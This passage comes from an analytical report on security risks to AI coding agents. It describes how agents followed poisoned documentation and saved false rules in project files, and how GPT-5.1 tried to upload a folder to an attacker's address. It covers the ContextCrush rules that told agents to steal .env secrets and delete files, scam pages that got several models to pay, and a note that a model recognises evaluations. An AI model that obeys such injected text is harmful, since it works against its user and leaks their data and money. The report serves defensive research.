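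These rates probably overstate the danger from agents, because an agent can check whether a package exists, while a model answering from memory can't. The security company TrendAI reports that the extra reasoning and tools of advanced coding agents help them catch invented names. In a control test by Bagmar and Saraf, the project's code used Celery, a popular Python library, but the documentation didn't name the package to install. All seven models worked out the right name every time. This was an easy case, though, because models know Celery well and are more likely to invent names for obscure tasks.

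The agent's check that a package exists also stops helping once an attacker has registered the name. Churchill describes an engineer at the software firm Softjourn whose coding agent recommended a package that an attacker had already registered. The registry would have supplied it without a warning. The engineer was following a company rule to inspect every package an AI recommends, and stopped on seeing that the project was a few days old and had almost no downloads.

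An invented name can also remain in use after the conversation it came from if someone writes it down. Aikido, another security company, traced a nonexistent package through a series of agent skills. People had copied the instructions from one skill to another without review, and each copy included a step for agents to run the package with npx, a tool that downloads and runs an npm package in one step. Aikido registered the name first, using a harmless placeholder.

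Aikido also searched the README of every package on npm for npx commands that refer to unclaimed names, whether a model or a person had made the mistake. By early 2026 it had registered 128 of those names. Web addresses have the same weakness. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls registering domains that models invent "phantom squatting". For an agent, an invented domain is as serious as a false package name, because some official install commands download a program from a web address and run it immediately.

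### False rules that stay in the project

A bad document can do more lasting harm than a single bad installation if the agent copies its advice into a project instruction file, such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md, which agents read for guidance every time they work on the project.

Mickey Shmueli tested this with Context Hub, a service that gives agents documentation written by its community. The AI researcher Andrew Ng introduced it as a possible Stack Overflow for agents, and it soon had more than 1,000 documents. The service is a sensible way to help agents that have trouble reading official manuals, but anyone can submit a document, and contributors could label their documents "official" without proving that they represented the company.

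In *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*, Shmueli (2026) worried that one false document could alter every project that used it. He wrote two guides, one for the payment company Stripe and one for Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts. In each guide, he included an extra package that didn't exist and an instruction for the agent to add a rule to CLAUDE.md requiring that package. In the Stripe guide, he claimed the package was necessary to comply with the card industry's security standard.

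Claude Code then followed each guide ten times with every combination of three models and four effort settings, for a total of 240 runs. Each row of the table gives a count out of 40 runs.

| Model and guide | Added the false package to the project | Saved a false rule in CLAUDE.md | Warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, Plaid | 40 | 35 | 0 |
| Haiku, Stripe | 40 | 36 | 0 |
| Sonnet, Plaid | 21 | 23 | 19 |
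| Sonnet, Stripe | 14 | 23 | 19 |
| Opus, Plaid | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Opus, Stripe | 0 | 15 | 9 |

Haiku added the package in every run and never called it suspicious. Sonnet sometimes warned the user about the package but added it anyway in the same run. Models in other tests similarly recognised a bad source and still relied on it. Sonnet added the package in 13 of 20 runs at the lowest effort setting and 7 of 20 at the highest.

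Opus never added the package to the code or the package list, but in 15 of the 40 Stripe runs it recorded it in CLAUDE.md as something the project needed. Perhaps it treated a note in a text file as less serious than code. More effort didn't prevent these notes, which appeared in one run at the lowest setting and four at the highest.

A saved rule can do more damage than a line of code because it changes what later agents have reason to trust. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, agents rejected the package in the error message because the project's files didn't mention it. That reason no longer applies once a false rule in CLAUDE.md mentions the package. Developers also share these files with colleagues, whose agents will load the same rule.

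Shmueli overstates his evidence when he describes this spread as proven. He showed that agents wrote the rule, but he restored a clean CLAUDE.md before each run, so no later agent read the rule. Whether a fresh session would install a package because of such a rule remains untested. Haiku seems likely to, since it accepted the same claim from a stranger's document.

The setup also favoured the attack. The system prompt told the agent always to consult Context Hub and to "Follow the setup steps in the documentation", and the request for the Stripe project repeated the point. An agent that had found the same guide in a web search might have been more careful. In addition, Shmueli served the documents from his own disk, to avoid putting false material on a public service, so the test doesn't show that Context Hub's reviewers would have accepted them. He did find that they often merged documentation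 within hours while proposed security fixes went unreviewed. (A similar service, Context7, had fixed a related flaw called ContextCrush the month before.)

Shmueli also has an interest in the result because he develops LAP, a competing tool that generates documentation from companies' official specifications and accepts no community contributions. But he disclosed this and published the full results, and he scored them by exact text matching, which leaves little room to judge them in his own favour.

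He recommends that Context Hub scan documents for packages it can't verify, and require proof that a contributor controls a company's domain before it labels a document official. Requiring that proof would stop impersonators, but it wouldn't have helped with the llms.txt files, which came from the companies' own domains. Users can protect themselves by requiring approval for any change to a project instruction file and checking each new rule as carefully as they would check code. In Shmueli's Stripe runs with Opus, a developer who reviewed only the code and the package list would have found nothing wrong.

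## Instructions hidden in web content

Shmueli's guides contained a false claim that the project needed a certain package, along with an instruction to write a rule into CLAUDE.md. An agent that believes the claim is mistaken about the software, but if it follows the instruction, it is working for someone other than its user. An attacker doesn't need a false claim to exploit an agent that follows such instructions, as the injected version of the payment blog post shows.

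### One sequence of text

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term prompt injection in September 2022. Developers were building simple applications that added the user's text to a fixed instruction, such as a request to translate the text into French. If the user typed a new instruction, the model often followed it instead. Willison took the name from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form.

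*Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) describes indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never uses the application directly.

Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) traces the weakness to applications that put the developer's instructions and outside text into a single context, with no reliable way to keep the two separate.

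Harnesses use labels to mark where the user's request begins and where a tool's output begins, and AI companies train their models to give the two different weight. But the labels are part of the same sequence as everything else, and models have only a learned tendency to follow them. OpenAI's ranking of instructions by authority sets out how its models should behave, but nothing in the sequence forces them to behave that way.

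### Obeying and believing

Defences should treat following a page's instructions and repeating its false claims as separate problems. In Dong and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 rarely followed injected instructions but often repeated false claims.

Documentation blurs this distinction because it consists largely of instructions, such as steps for installing one thing, configuring another and then running a test. An agent that refused to follow any instructions in a manual couldn't use manuals at all.

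Some legitimate instructions are now written specifically for AI readers. The *Changelog* (2026) of Context7, a service that supplies documentation to agents, opens with an instruction to fetch an index file before exploring further. Context7's MCP server also adds a notice to some tool results, according to the release notes *github upstash/context7 @upstash/context7-mcp@2.3.0*, with instructions for the assistant to run a setup command, once the user has explicitly agreed, so that a frequent anonymous user can sign in. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* begins with a directive telling AI agents not to follow the malicious examples further down the page.

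Web pages can contain legitimate instructions for AI agents, so a better test for an attack is whether the action serves the user's request. Fetching an index helps someone who wants to read the documentation, but emailing a configuration file to a stranger doesn't help someone who wants to take card payments.

An attacker can get around this test by disguising the harmful action as a step in the task. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes fake documentation for a Python library, with hidden text instructing agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. An agent that pays has obeyed the page, but may have done so because it believed a false claim about the library. Training a model to refuse commands unrelated to its task wouldn't necessarily prevent this.

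### From the page to the action

An injected instruction has to pass through four stages before it does any harm: placement, retrieval, reading and action.

Hidden instructions are easy to place on the web, because anyone can set up a website or post a comment on someone else's. In the web archive that Khodayari and colleagues searched, site operators had put 80.6% of the injections on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that sites host for others, such as job postings, and 1.8% were in comments and similar posts.

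Retrieval is harder because the page competes with others. The operator of the fake library site filled it with search terms about installing the library and fixing its errors. Because the library did not exist, few other pages would have competed in searches for its name. But an agent would search for that name only after seeing it somewhere. The operator also had ten GitHub repositories that linked to this site and similar ones, perhaps to spread the names.

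An agent can read a hidden instruction only if the instruction survives the page's conversion to text and appears before the point where the fetch tool truncates the page. In Claude Code, a small model reads the page, and the main model usually sees the instruction only if the small model repeats it or acts on it in its answer. This may not have been designed as a defence, but it adds an obstacle for the attacker.

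A hidden instruction can only trigger actions that the agent's tools and permissions allow. An instruction to email a file does no harm if the agent can't send email or make any other outside connection. Coding agents usually have command-line access, which is enough for most of what an attacker might want to do.

### Why invisible text reaches the model

A web page contains text and style rules that set the text's colour, size and position. A browser applies these rules, so a person cannot see text that is white on a white background or positioned far off the screen. Programs that extract text for AI models usually keep the words and ignore the styles, so the model receives the hidden text as ordinary text.

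In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) demonstrated hidden instructions with a fake council page about bin collections, which listed a subscription at £52. He added six instructions for AI readers to create a file, run a command, create a task, email his configuration files, start a second agent, and falsely state that the subscription was free.

Five of the six instructions were invisible to an ordinary visitor, and the sixth was a visible note addressed to AI assistants. Four reached the model: the visible note, white text on a white background, a block hidden by the page's style rules, and a one-pixel element. The extractor dropped the other two, which were in a code comment and in an image's alternative text, the description that screen readers use. The model's input therefore contained the correct price and, a few lines later, an instruction to give a different one.

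Saxton then asked his home AI system about the bins in three ways, including through a research agent that could run commands and write files. Each time, it answered correctly, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and carried out none of them. He checked afterwards for new files, tasks, emails and agents and found none. This test used one page on one person's system, so it shows how hidden text gets through but gives little evidence of how often agents obey it. Saxton doesn't rely on the model's refusal, because the next page will be worded differently.

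Conversion also removes evidence that the text was hidden. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different injections from real websites and asked 13 models to summarise the pages in four formats, making 5,200 trials. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of trials with plain text, 1.1% with the page's HTML, 1.1% with a structured snapshot from a browser, and 0.2% with the server's complete raw response. The researchers say this is because the richer formats show the model where the text was and how it was hidden, while plain text makes it look like any other sentence.

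Failed trials explain some of the difference. Errors ended 20.3% of the HTML trials and 25.8% of the raw-response trials, mainly because the input was too long for the model. But leaving out the failed trials raises the HTML figure only to about 1.4%, so the gap remains. The plain-text figure may even be too low, because converting a page to plain text removes its HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends before the page. About half of all the injections the researchers collected were in headers, so some of the plain-text trials may not have included the injection at all.

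This also means that many injections on the web can't affect an ordinary coding agent, because its fetch tool discards the part of the response that contains them. The limitation that keeps most coding agents from reading some official manuals would also protect them from instructions that appear only when the page runs a program. Unit 42 found one such page, which assembled its hidden text in the visitor's browser after a delay so that security scanners would miss it.

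### ContextCrush

An attacker can skip much of this work if a service that developers already trust will deliver the instructions. Context7, a service meant to solve the problem of outdated and unreadable documentation, had this weakness until February 2026. Developers connect its MCP server to a coding agent such as Cursor or Claude Code so that the agent can request a library's current documentation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*, the server had more than eight million npm downloads.

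Context7 let library maintainers add "Custom Rules", instructions to help AI assistants use the documentation properly. For instance, a maintainer might tell agents to avoid a function that was about to be removed. But anyone with a GitHub account could register a new library and write rules for it, and Context7 delivered those rules to agents exactly as submitted. Researchers at Noma Labs, part of Noma Security, discovered the flaw and called it ContextCrush.

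The attack needed no access to the victim's machine. The attacker would register a library, add malicious rules and wait for a developer's agent to request the library's documentation. Context7 would then send the rules along with the documentation, through a tool the developer had deliberately installed.

Noma's researchers tested this by creating a poisoned library entry. In its rules, they instructed the agent to look for .env files, where programmers often keep passwords and keys, and to send their contents to a repository under the attacker's control. They then instructed it to delete local files, presenting this as a cleanup task. The agent carried out these instructions with the permissions it had on the developer's machine. The published account gives no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack could work but not how reliably.

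An attacker would also have needed agents to choose their library from Context7's list. A search for one popular web framework returned dozens of related sources. *Inside Context7's Quality Stack* (2025), published two months before the disclosure by Upstash, which runs Context7, described how the company used source reputation to guide models towards trustworthy libraries. Noma's researchers pointed out that people can manipulate signals such as GitHub reputation, popularity rankings and trust scores.

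Noma disclosed the flaw to Upstash on 18 February. Upstash began work on a fix the next day, and by 23 February it had introduced checks that clean up the rules, along with other safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine reports no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw in a real attack.

Cleaning up the rules blocks the most direct route for an attack, but attackers can also put harmful instructions in the documentation itself. Shmueli's guides for Context Hub, for example, presented the false package and the CLAUDE.md rule as ordinary setup steps. To catch such steps, a filter would have to determine whether each one was appropriate for that library, which is much harder than detecting an order to steal passwords.

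In August 2026, a vulnerability in Context7 received the number CVE-2026-75130. It is almost certainly ContextCrush, although the entry doesn't use that name. VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions*, the advisory from the company that assigned the number, credits Eli Ainhorn of Noma Security with the discovery. It describes unsanitized text in a "Custom AI Instructions" feature, with the same results, the theft of credentials from environment files and the deletion of the victim's files. Lutra Security's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* (2026), a copy of the record, gives the publication date as 18 August, six months after the disclosure. The description doesn't mention the February fix, so a reader in August could easily have mistaken the flaw for a new one.

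Infosecurity Magazine calls the flaw critical, but NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists a medium score of 6.4 out of 10 from VulnCheck. NVD had not added its own score. VulnCheck rated the potential damage as none for Context7 itself but high for other systems, here the developers' machines, which may partly explain why the score is lower than the description suggests.

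### Sightings on the live web

Four investigations published in 2026 looked for injections on real websites. The table summarises how they collected pages and whether they tested any models.

| Investigation | Source of the pages | Injections reported | Models that obeyed in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, plus targeted searches of two other services | 15,387 on 11,722 pages | 81 of 5,200 summarising trials |
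| Google | Common Crawl's monthly archives, with 2–3 billion pages each | No total given | Not tested |
| Unit 42 | The company's own security data | Twelve cases described, no total given | Not tested |
| Zscaler | Malicious sites its researchers identified | Two campaigns | 4 of 26 models paid in a sandbox |

Only the study by Khodayari and colleagues allows an estimate of how common injections are. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about the subject. The Common Crawl part of their search produced 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. An agent that fetched 100 randomly chosen pages a day would fetch a page with an injection roughly every three and a half years.

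Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents, though the measured rate is low. But agents don't choose pages at random, and the fake library site shows that attackers can tailor a page to a particular search. The estimate is a minimum, since the phrases would miss disguised or non-English instructions, and a malicious site can show its injection only to visitors it recognises as AI agents.

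Most of the injections weren't trying to take over a coding agent. Khodayari and colleagues classified them by aim, with some counted under more than one:

| Aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stopping it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Making it reveal that it is an AI | 3,096 |
| Replacing its task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
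| Promoting a product, source, site or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

The first row includes 157 attempts to make the AI run a destructive command, such as deleting a database. Together with the data theft attempts, these make up only about 1% of the total. Much of the rest comes from site owners who object to automated visitors. For example, some add an instruction to their forms telling any AI that fills them in to include a particular word in its answer, which exposes bots without harming anyone.

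Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections directly tell the model to abandon its task, but this is probably partly because they found the pages by searching for phrases of that kind. Their method is likely to miss some of the injections that would be most dangerous to a coding agent, because an instruction written as an ordinary setup step might contain none of those phrases. It could also have missed an attack like ContextCrush, because a web archive wouldn't necessarily include the contents of a documentation service.

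Google used a similar method, with its Gemini model sorting the matches before people reviewed them. It found pranks, attempts to influence search results, and efforts to keep AI agents away. One page contained text meant to send agents to another page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of data theft attempts and several sites with commands to delete the user's files. Most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners and didn't use the advanced techniques that security researchers have published.

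Google also found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. An increase is plausible, since more capable agents make better targets. But without the underlying counts, readers can't tell whether cases rose from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300, so the figure doesn't show how serious the problem has become.

Unit 42 gives a more alarming account, writing that attackers are "actively" using the technique as a weapon. In its most elaborate example, a scam page for military glasses contained 24 separate injection attempts meant to make an automated advertising reviewer approve the page. Other pages tried to get agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, buy running shoes or make a donation. Of the attackers' aims in its data, 28.6% were to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% were to destroy data.

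Unit 42 rates severity by what the author wanted, because it has little information on which attacks succeed. A command on a personal website telling an AI to delete its database therefore counts as critical, even if the owner meant it as a joke or a protest and no agent would comply. Google's account of similar commands is more cautious and probably more accurate. The scam page and the requests for money are better evidence of criminal interest.

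The two collections also differ in how often the text is hidden. In Unit 42's data, visible text was the most common delivery method, at 37.8%, so a filter that looks only for hidden text would miss a large share of those injections. Khodayari and colleagues rechecked the injections in page elements, and only 236 of the 2,939 they could still locate (8%) were visible. The researchers collected their pages in different ways, so both figures may be accurate.

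### Demonstrations

Zscaler's tests most closely match a coding agent's situation. The fake library's documentation looked normal to a human reader, but its hidden text and structured data (labels that help search engines classify a page) contained instructions for agents to buy the licence. The site accepted cards and cryptocurrency, and after a cryptocurrency payment it displayed a fake key. Human visitors saw the payment options too, so the scam didn't depend on AI.

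Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, gave it no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models in a sandbox where no real money could move. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two Llama models were the only four that paid. The test shows that a scam already on the web could have taken money from an agent set up that way. Zscaler says it demonstrates "measurable real-world impact", though the test harmed nobody and an agent that can spend without limit or approval is an unusually easy target.

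The second campaign used a copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at a lookalike address. Hidden text instructed AI systems to treat it as the official site and rank it first. When Zscaler also gave the models the real DeBank site, all 26 identified the copy as fake. GPT-5.4 accepted the copy when given other sources but not the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given no other sources. The test can't show whether the hidden text caused these errors or the copy was convincing enough without it. Access to the official site prevented the error in both models, but in the payment example the login wall removes that protection.

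### Confirmed harm

None of the four investigations found an agent in ordinary use that obeyed instructions injected into a web page and harmed its user. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which an attack like the one on the scam page fooled a working advertising checker. The cryptocurrency address in Zscaler's first campaign had received payments, but they were larger than the amount the site asked for, and Zscaler suggests they came from earlier scams. A running-shoe site linked to that campaign is also among Unit 42's twelve cases, so adding the two companies' findings would count it twice.

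This is less reassuring than it may seem, because a survey of web pages can find hidden instructions but not whether any agent followed them. If an agent reads a page and sends a password to a stranger, the page doesn't change, and the evidence is in the agent's logs and on the stranger's server. The user may not notice, especially if the agent also finishes the task. Finding such cases would require records of what agents did, which are held by AI companies and their customers. None of these investigations examined those records.

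## How well models and filters resist injected instructions

Laboratory tests can measure how often agents obey hidden instructions, which surveys of the web can't. The tester gives the agent a bad page directly, so the attack success rate combines the last two factors in the risk per task.

Designers can try to lower that rate by training the model, or by marking, screening or rewriting outside text before the main model uses it.

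### Training a model to rank instructions

OpenAI's ranking of instructions by authority has an effect only if the model has learned to follow it. The model learns this from training examples in which instructions conflict. For example, it might be asked to summarise a web page that contains an order to email a password. Training rewards it for writing the summary and ignoring the order. After many such examples, the model tends to treat orders in tool output as part of the material it is reading.

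OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how the company now produces these examples using GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. In each practice scenario, GPT-Red controls some of the text an agent will read, such as a web page banner or the body of an email. It earns a reward when the attack works, while the defending models earn one for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI then used the trained GPT-Red to help train GPT-5.6.

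In one example, a user asked for customer interviews about a database feature. The search returned a file with an upload address in its metadata, followed by a passage that imitated the model's reasoning and cited a system rule requiring the upload. GPT-5.1 tried to send an internal folder to the address. GPT-5.6 dismissed the passage as "weird injected tool output instructions". According to OpenAI, attacks with forged reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

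That is a large improvement, but training only makes a model more likely to resist injected instructions. The model still has to work out who wrote each passage, and an attacker can look for a disguise that the training didn't cover. A model can also become too suspicious, as DeepSeek did when it doubted YUL's correct messages about new software versions. A model that refused everything would be very hard to attack but useless. OpenAI tested for loss of usefulness and found that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected.

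### Marking outside text as data

A harness can help the model recognize outside text by marking where it begins and ends. In the simplest version, the harness puts a tag at each end of a fetched page and tells the model that nothing between the tags is an instruction. An attacker who knows the tag can include a closing tag in the page, followed by text that looks like a new message from the user. The harness can prevent this by using a different random tag for each page.

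Other versions mark the text throughout. The harness can put an unusual character between the words, or encode the whole page in a form that the model can read but is unlikely to treat as a user's request. These methods make it easier for the model to tell where a passage came from. But they can cause errors, especially in code examples, where one misplaced character can break a command.

Marking works best when the agent has no reason to follow any instructions on the page, such as when it summarises a news article. A coding agent opens a tutorial to follow its steps, so even when the text is marked, it has to decide which steps serve the user.

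### Screening pages with a classifier

A classifier scores how likely a page is to contain an injection. If the score exceeds a threshold, the harness can block the page, remove the suspicious passage or warn the model. A low threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless pages.

False alarms are a serious problem because injections are rare. Khodayari and colleagues found an injection on about one page in 124,000 in their web archive. Suppose, as a hypothetical and generous case, that a classifier catches every injection and wrongly flags only one harmless page in 1,000. In 124,000 pages, it would raise one correct alarm and about 124 false ones.

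The false alarms would probably be most common on pages that programmers need. Manuals are full of commands, and security articles quote injections to explain them. A developer whose filter keeps blocking useful pages will want a higher threshold, which lets more attacks through.

A classifier also has to read the same text as the agent. If it checks only what a browser displays, it will miss white text on a white background. If it downloads its own copy, a malicious site may send it a clean page and send the injection only to the agent. Attackers with access to the classifier can also reword a page until it passes.

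### Reading through a second model

In a pipeline like Claude Code's, a small reader model takes a page and a question and returns a short answer to the main model. An injected instruction has to survive this step to reach the main model, and a reader without tools can't carry out the instruction itself.

But the reader is also a language model, so an attacker can target it. In the payment example, the hidden paragraph might lead it to write that setup includes sending the configuration file to a certain address. The main model would then receive the attacker's instruction as part of an apparently helpful answer, without clues from the original page such as the white text. The models that Khodayari and colleagues tested followed injections more often in plain text than in HTML, which suggests that such clues matter.

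A second model can also leave out information the user needs, such as the signature check in the payment company's manual. A designer could ask it for longer answers, but these would make it easier for injected text to get through.

### Why these defences miss false claims

All four defences look for instructions that the user didn't authorise. The false blog post in the payment example contains no such instructions, just an ordinary install command with one wrong letter in the package name.

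Two tutorials may be identical except for one letter in the name of the package they tell the reader to install. A classifier trained on injections would have no basis for flagging either one. The page text doesn't show which package belongs to the payment company, so the harness would have to check the company's website or the registry. Ranking instructions by source doesn't help, because the user asked the agent to install the library, and neither does marking the page as data, since the agent is already correctly using it that way. A second model that reads the page would still return the install command because it answers the question.

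According to OpenAI guidance from March 2026, as summarised by the security vendor Penligent, the most effective injections increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of deception that works on people. The fake library that charged agents for a licence key is an example.

A low rate of following injected instructions doesn't show that a model resists false information on the pages it reads. In Dong and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 had a low rate but still often repeated misinformation.

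### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test replays a saved list of attacks. It is easy to repeat and can show whether a new version of a model does better than the last one on the same attacks. But developers can train models on similar attacks until the test is no longer very informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, explains that the company dropped two older injection tests because recent models had saturated them, meaning that scores had almost no room left to rise.

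An adaptive attack is tailored to a particular defence. The attacker tries some text, observes what the agent does, and revises the text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, tested published defences this way and found that adaptive attacks defeated most of them. A defence that blocks every attack on an old list may therefore fail against new attacks designed to get past it.

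Nasr and colleagues also held a competition for human attackers, with ten models and five defences. Each challenge paired a user's task with an attacker's task, and competitors had to write text that made the agent complete both. This standard is demanding and realistic, because a user who receives the finished work has less reason to suspect an attack. The study's automated attacks only had to complete the attacker's task, so their success rates aren't directly comparable with those of the human competitors.

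Automated attackers have since become much stronger. OpenAI had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in the scenarios from an earlier public competition. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human competitors. A good record against human testers can therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

### One attempt and many

An attacker can usually try more than once, and the risk adds up over attempts as it does over tasks. For *n* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*:

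*chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of success.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, shows that repeated injection attempts can greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. According to VentureBeat, the card covers an agent that operated a graphical interface with extended thinking turned on. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the rate by the 200th attempt to 57.1%.

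These figures also show that the formula is wrong to treat attempts as independent. If they were, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would produce a cumulative rate above 78.6% by the eighth attempt and very close to 100% by the 200th. Probably some scenarios were easy to attack and others resisted every attempt. An average rate hides this difference, which an attacker can exploit by choosing the easier scenarios.

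None of 200 injection attempts succeeded against the same model in a constrained coding environment, even without safeguards. This is encouraging for coding agents, but it doesn't prove that the true success rate is zero. If the attempts were independent and the true rate were 1.5%, a tester would still see no successes in 200 attempts about 5% of the time. A developer's own machine may also give the agent more tools and more outside text to read than the test did.

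### What the laboratories report

Each published rate applies to one combination of attack, tools and safeguards. The rows in the table come from different tests, so only figures within a row are comparable. All are failure rates, so lower is better.

| Models | Attack | Tools | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-6 Astra | Indirect injections from OpenAI's GPT-Red tests | Agents reading third-party content | Apparently none | 3.77%, then 0.21%, averaged per query |
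| Claude Opus 4.8, then Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | Coding | Not stated | 2.09%, then 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Repeated attempts | Graphical interface, extended thinking | None, then safeguards on | 78.6%, then 57.1%, by the 200th attempt |

OpenAI publishes the share of attacks resisted, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in the first row. It ran its jailbreak tests, in which the user tries to get harmful help, without its production safeguards. The injection figures also seem to describe the model without those safeguards.

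OpenAI's lowest failure rates are for direct injections, in which the user tries to override instructions with higher authority. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of these. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. The measured failure rate for these indirect attacks was about 75 times the direct rate, so the direct rate understates the danger from web pages.

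Another weakness of OpenAI's test is that the attacks come from GPT-Red, which also supplied attacks for training. OpenAI kept the test scenarios out of training, so the results show that the resistance carries over to new situations, but they are weaker evidence of how it would hold up against a different attacker. For jailbreaks, OpenAI also uses attackers that it left out of training, and in one test the model succeeds only if it withstands every attempt. The same two checks would make the injection figures more informative.

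The figures for Fable 5 come from Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised Anthropic's system card in June. Their meaning depends on what Anthropic counted. If 0.41% is the chance of success per attempt, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded, Fable 5 is far more resistant than that. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them.

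A company that deploys a cheaper model, such as GPT-6 Sol, can't rely on Astra's score of 99.79%. OpenAI's October update gave Sol a score of 97.13% against indirect injections, a failure rate of 2.87% (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The October test may have used different attacks from the September one, so the scores don't show how much weaker Sol is than Astra.

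For the same reason, these rates don't apply to the newest models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, two versions after Fable 5, on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review by Mowshowitz (2026), lists a section on prompt injection in agents in the model's system card. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

Newer models aren't always more robust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI found regressions in jailbreak resistance and adjusted both models' refusal boundaries in response. Jailbreaks come from users, so this doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is worse at resisting instructions injected through web pages. OpenAI also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises when it is being evaluated. If a model is more careful during tests, injected instructions will succeed less often in tests than in ordinary use.

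### Public competitions

Competitions test models against attackers whom the developer didn't choose. Gray Swan runs a public arena for indirect injection, which it built with the UK AI Security Institute, a US government centre and several AI companies. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), participants try to make agents take irreversible harmful actions, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making payments. The arena has held repeated rounds since late 2025, most recently in August 2026.

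*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a large public competition that covered coding, computer use and other tools. The organisers turned its results into a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks targeting 41 harmful behaviours. The benchmark includes up to nine attacks for each pairing of a model and a behaviour, but some pairings have none because nobody found a successful attack.

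Because the organisers kept only attacks that had worked, a model's failure rate on this benchmark doesn't measure how likely a typical attempt is to succeed. The organisers also gave each participating laboratory the full data on attacks against its own models. This helps the laboratories fix weaknesses, but a later model may then do well on the benchmark partly because its training included those attacks. New rounds with new attacks are a better test.

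Reflection, the company behind Beam, is co-sponsoring a three-week Gray Swan bug bounty on indirect injection. The *Beam Model Technical Report* calls it the largest AI red-teaming challenge to date, though as a sponsor Reflection has a reason to promote it. An advantage of the contest is that participants attack production harnesses, so the results should reflect the safeguards and permissions of actual products.

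Even when models face the same attacks, it is hard to tell whether differences in their results come from the models or their surroundings. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) addresses this by testing 14 models with adaptive attacks and isolating individual variables. Bagmar and Saraf's installation tests show why this is necessary, since moving the same model to another harness could reverse its result.

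### Applying the risk formula

GPT-6 Astra's 0.21% can stand in for the last two factors of the risk per task. The first factor has to be a guess. Suppose the agent meets one injected page in 1% of its tasks:

0.01 × 0.0021 = 0.000021

That is about one harmful action in 48,000 tasks, or a 2% chance of at least one in 1,000 independent tasks. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.77%, that chance would be 31%. On these assumptions, better training turned a likely yearly problem for a small team into a rare one.

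The calculation assumes that the page contains an average attack, but an attacker can try many versions on his own copy of the agent and publish one that works. If each attempt has a 0.21% chance of success, he would need about 330 independent attempts for an even chance of finding one. A program could make that many in an afternoon without the victim seeing any of them.

GPT-Red has shown that rehearsing an attack can work. OpenAI let it practise on a simulation of an agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

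If the attacker's chosen page works half the time, the sum changes:

0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

That is one harmful action in 200 tasks, or a more than 99% chance of at least one in 1,000 tasks. The 50% figure is hypothetical, and an attack that works once in testing may work much less often on someone else's machine. But the comparison shows that a low average rate protects users mainly from attackers who don't test their attacks first.

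### Manageable risk or no boundary

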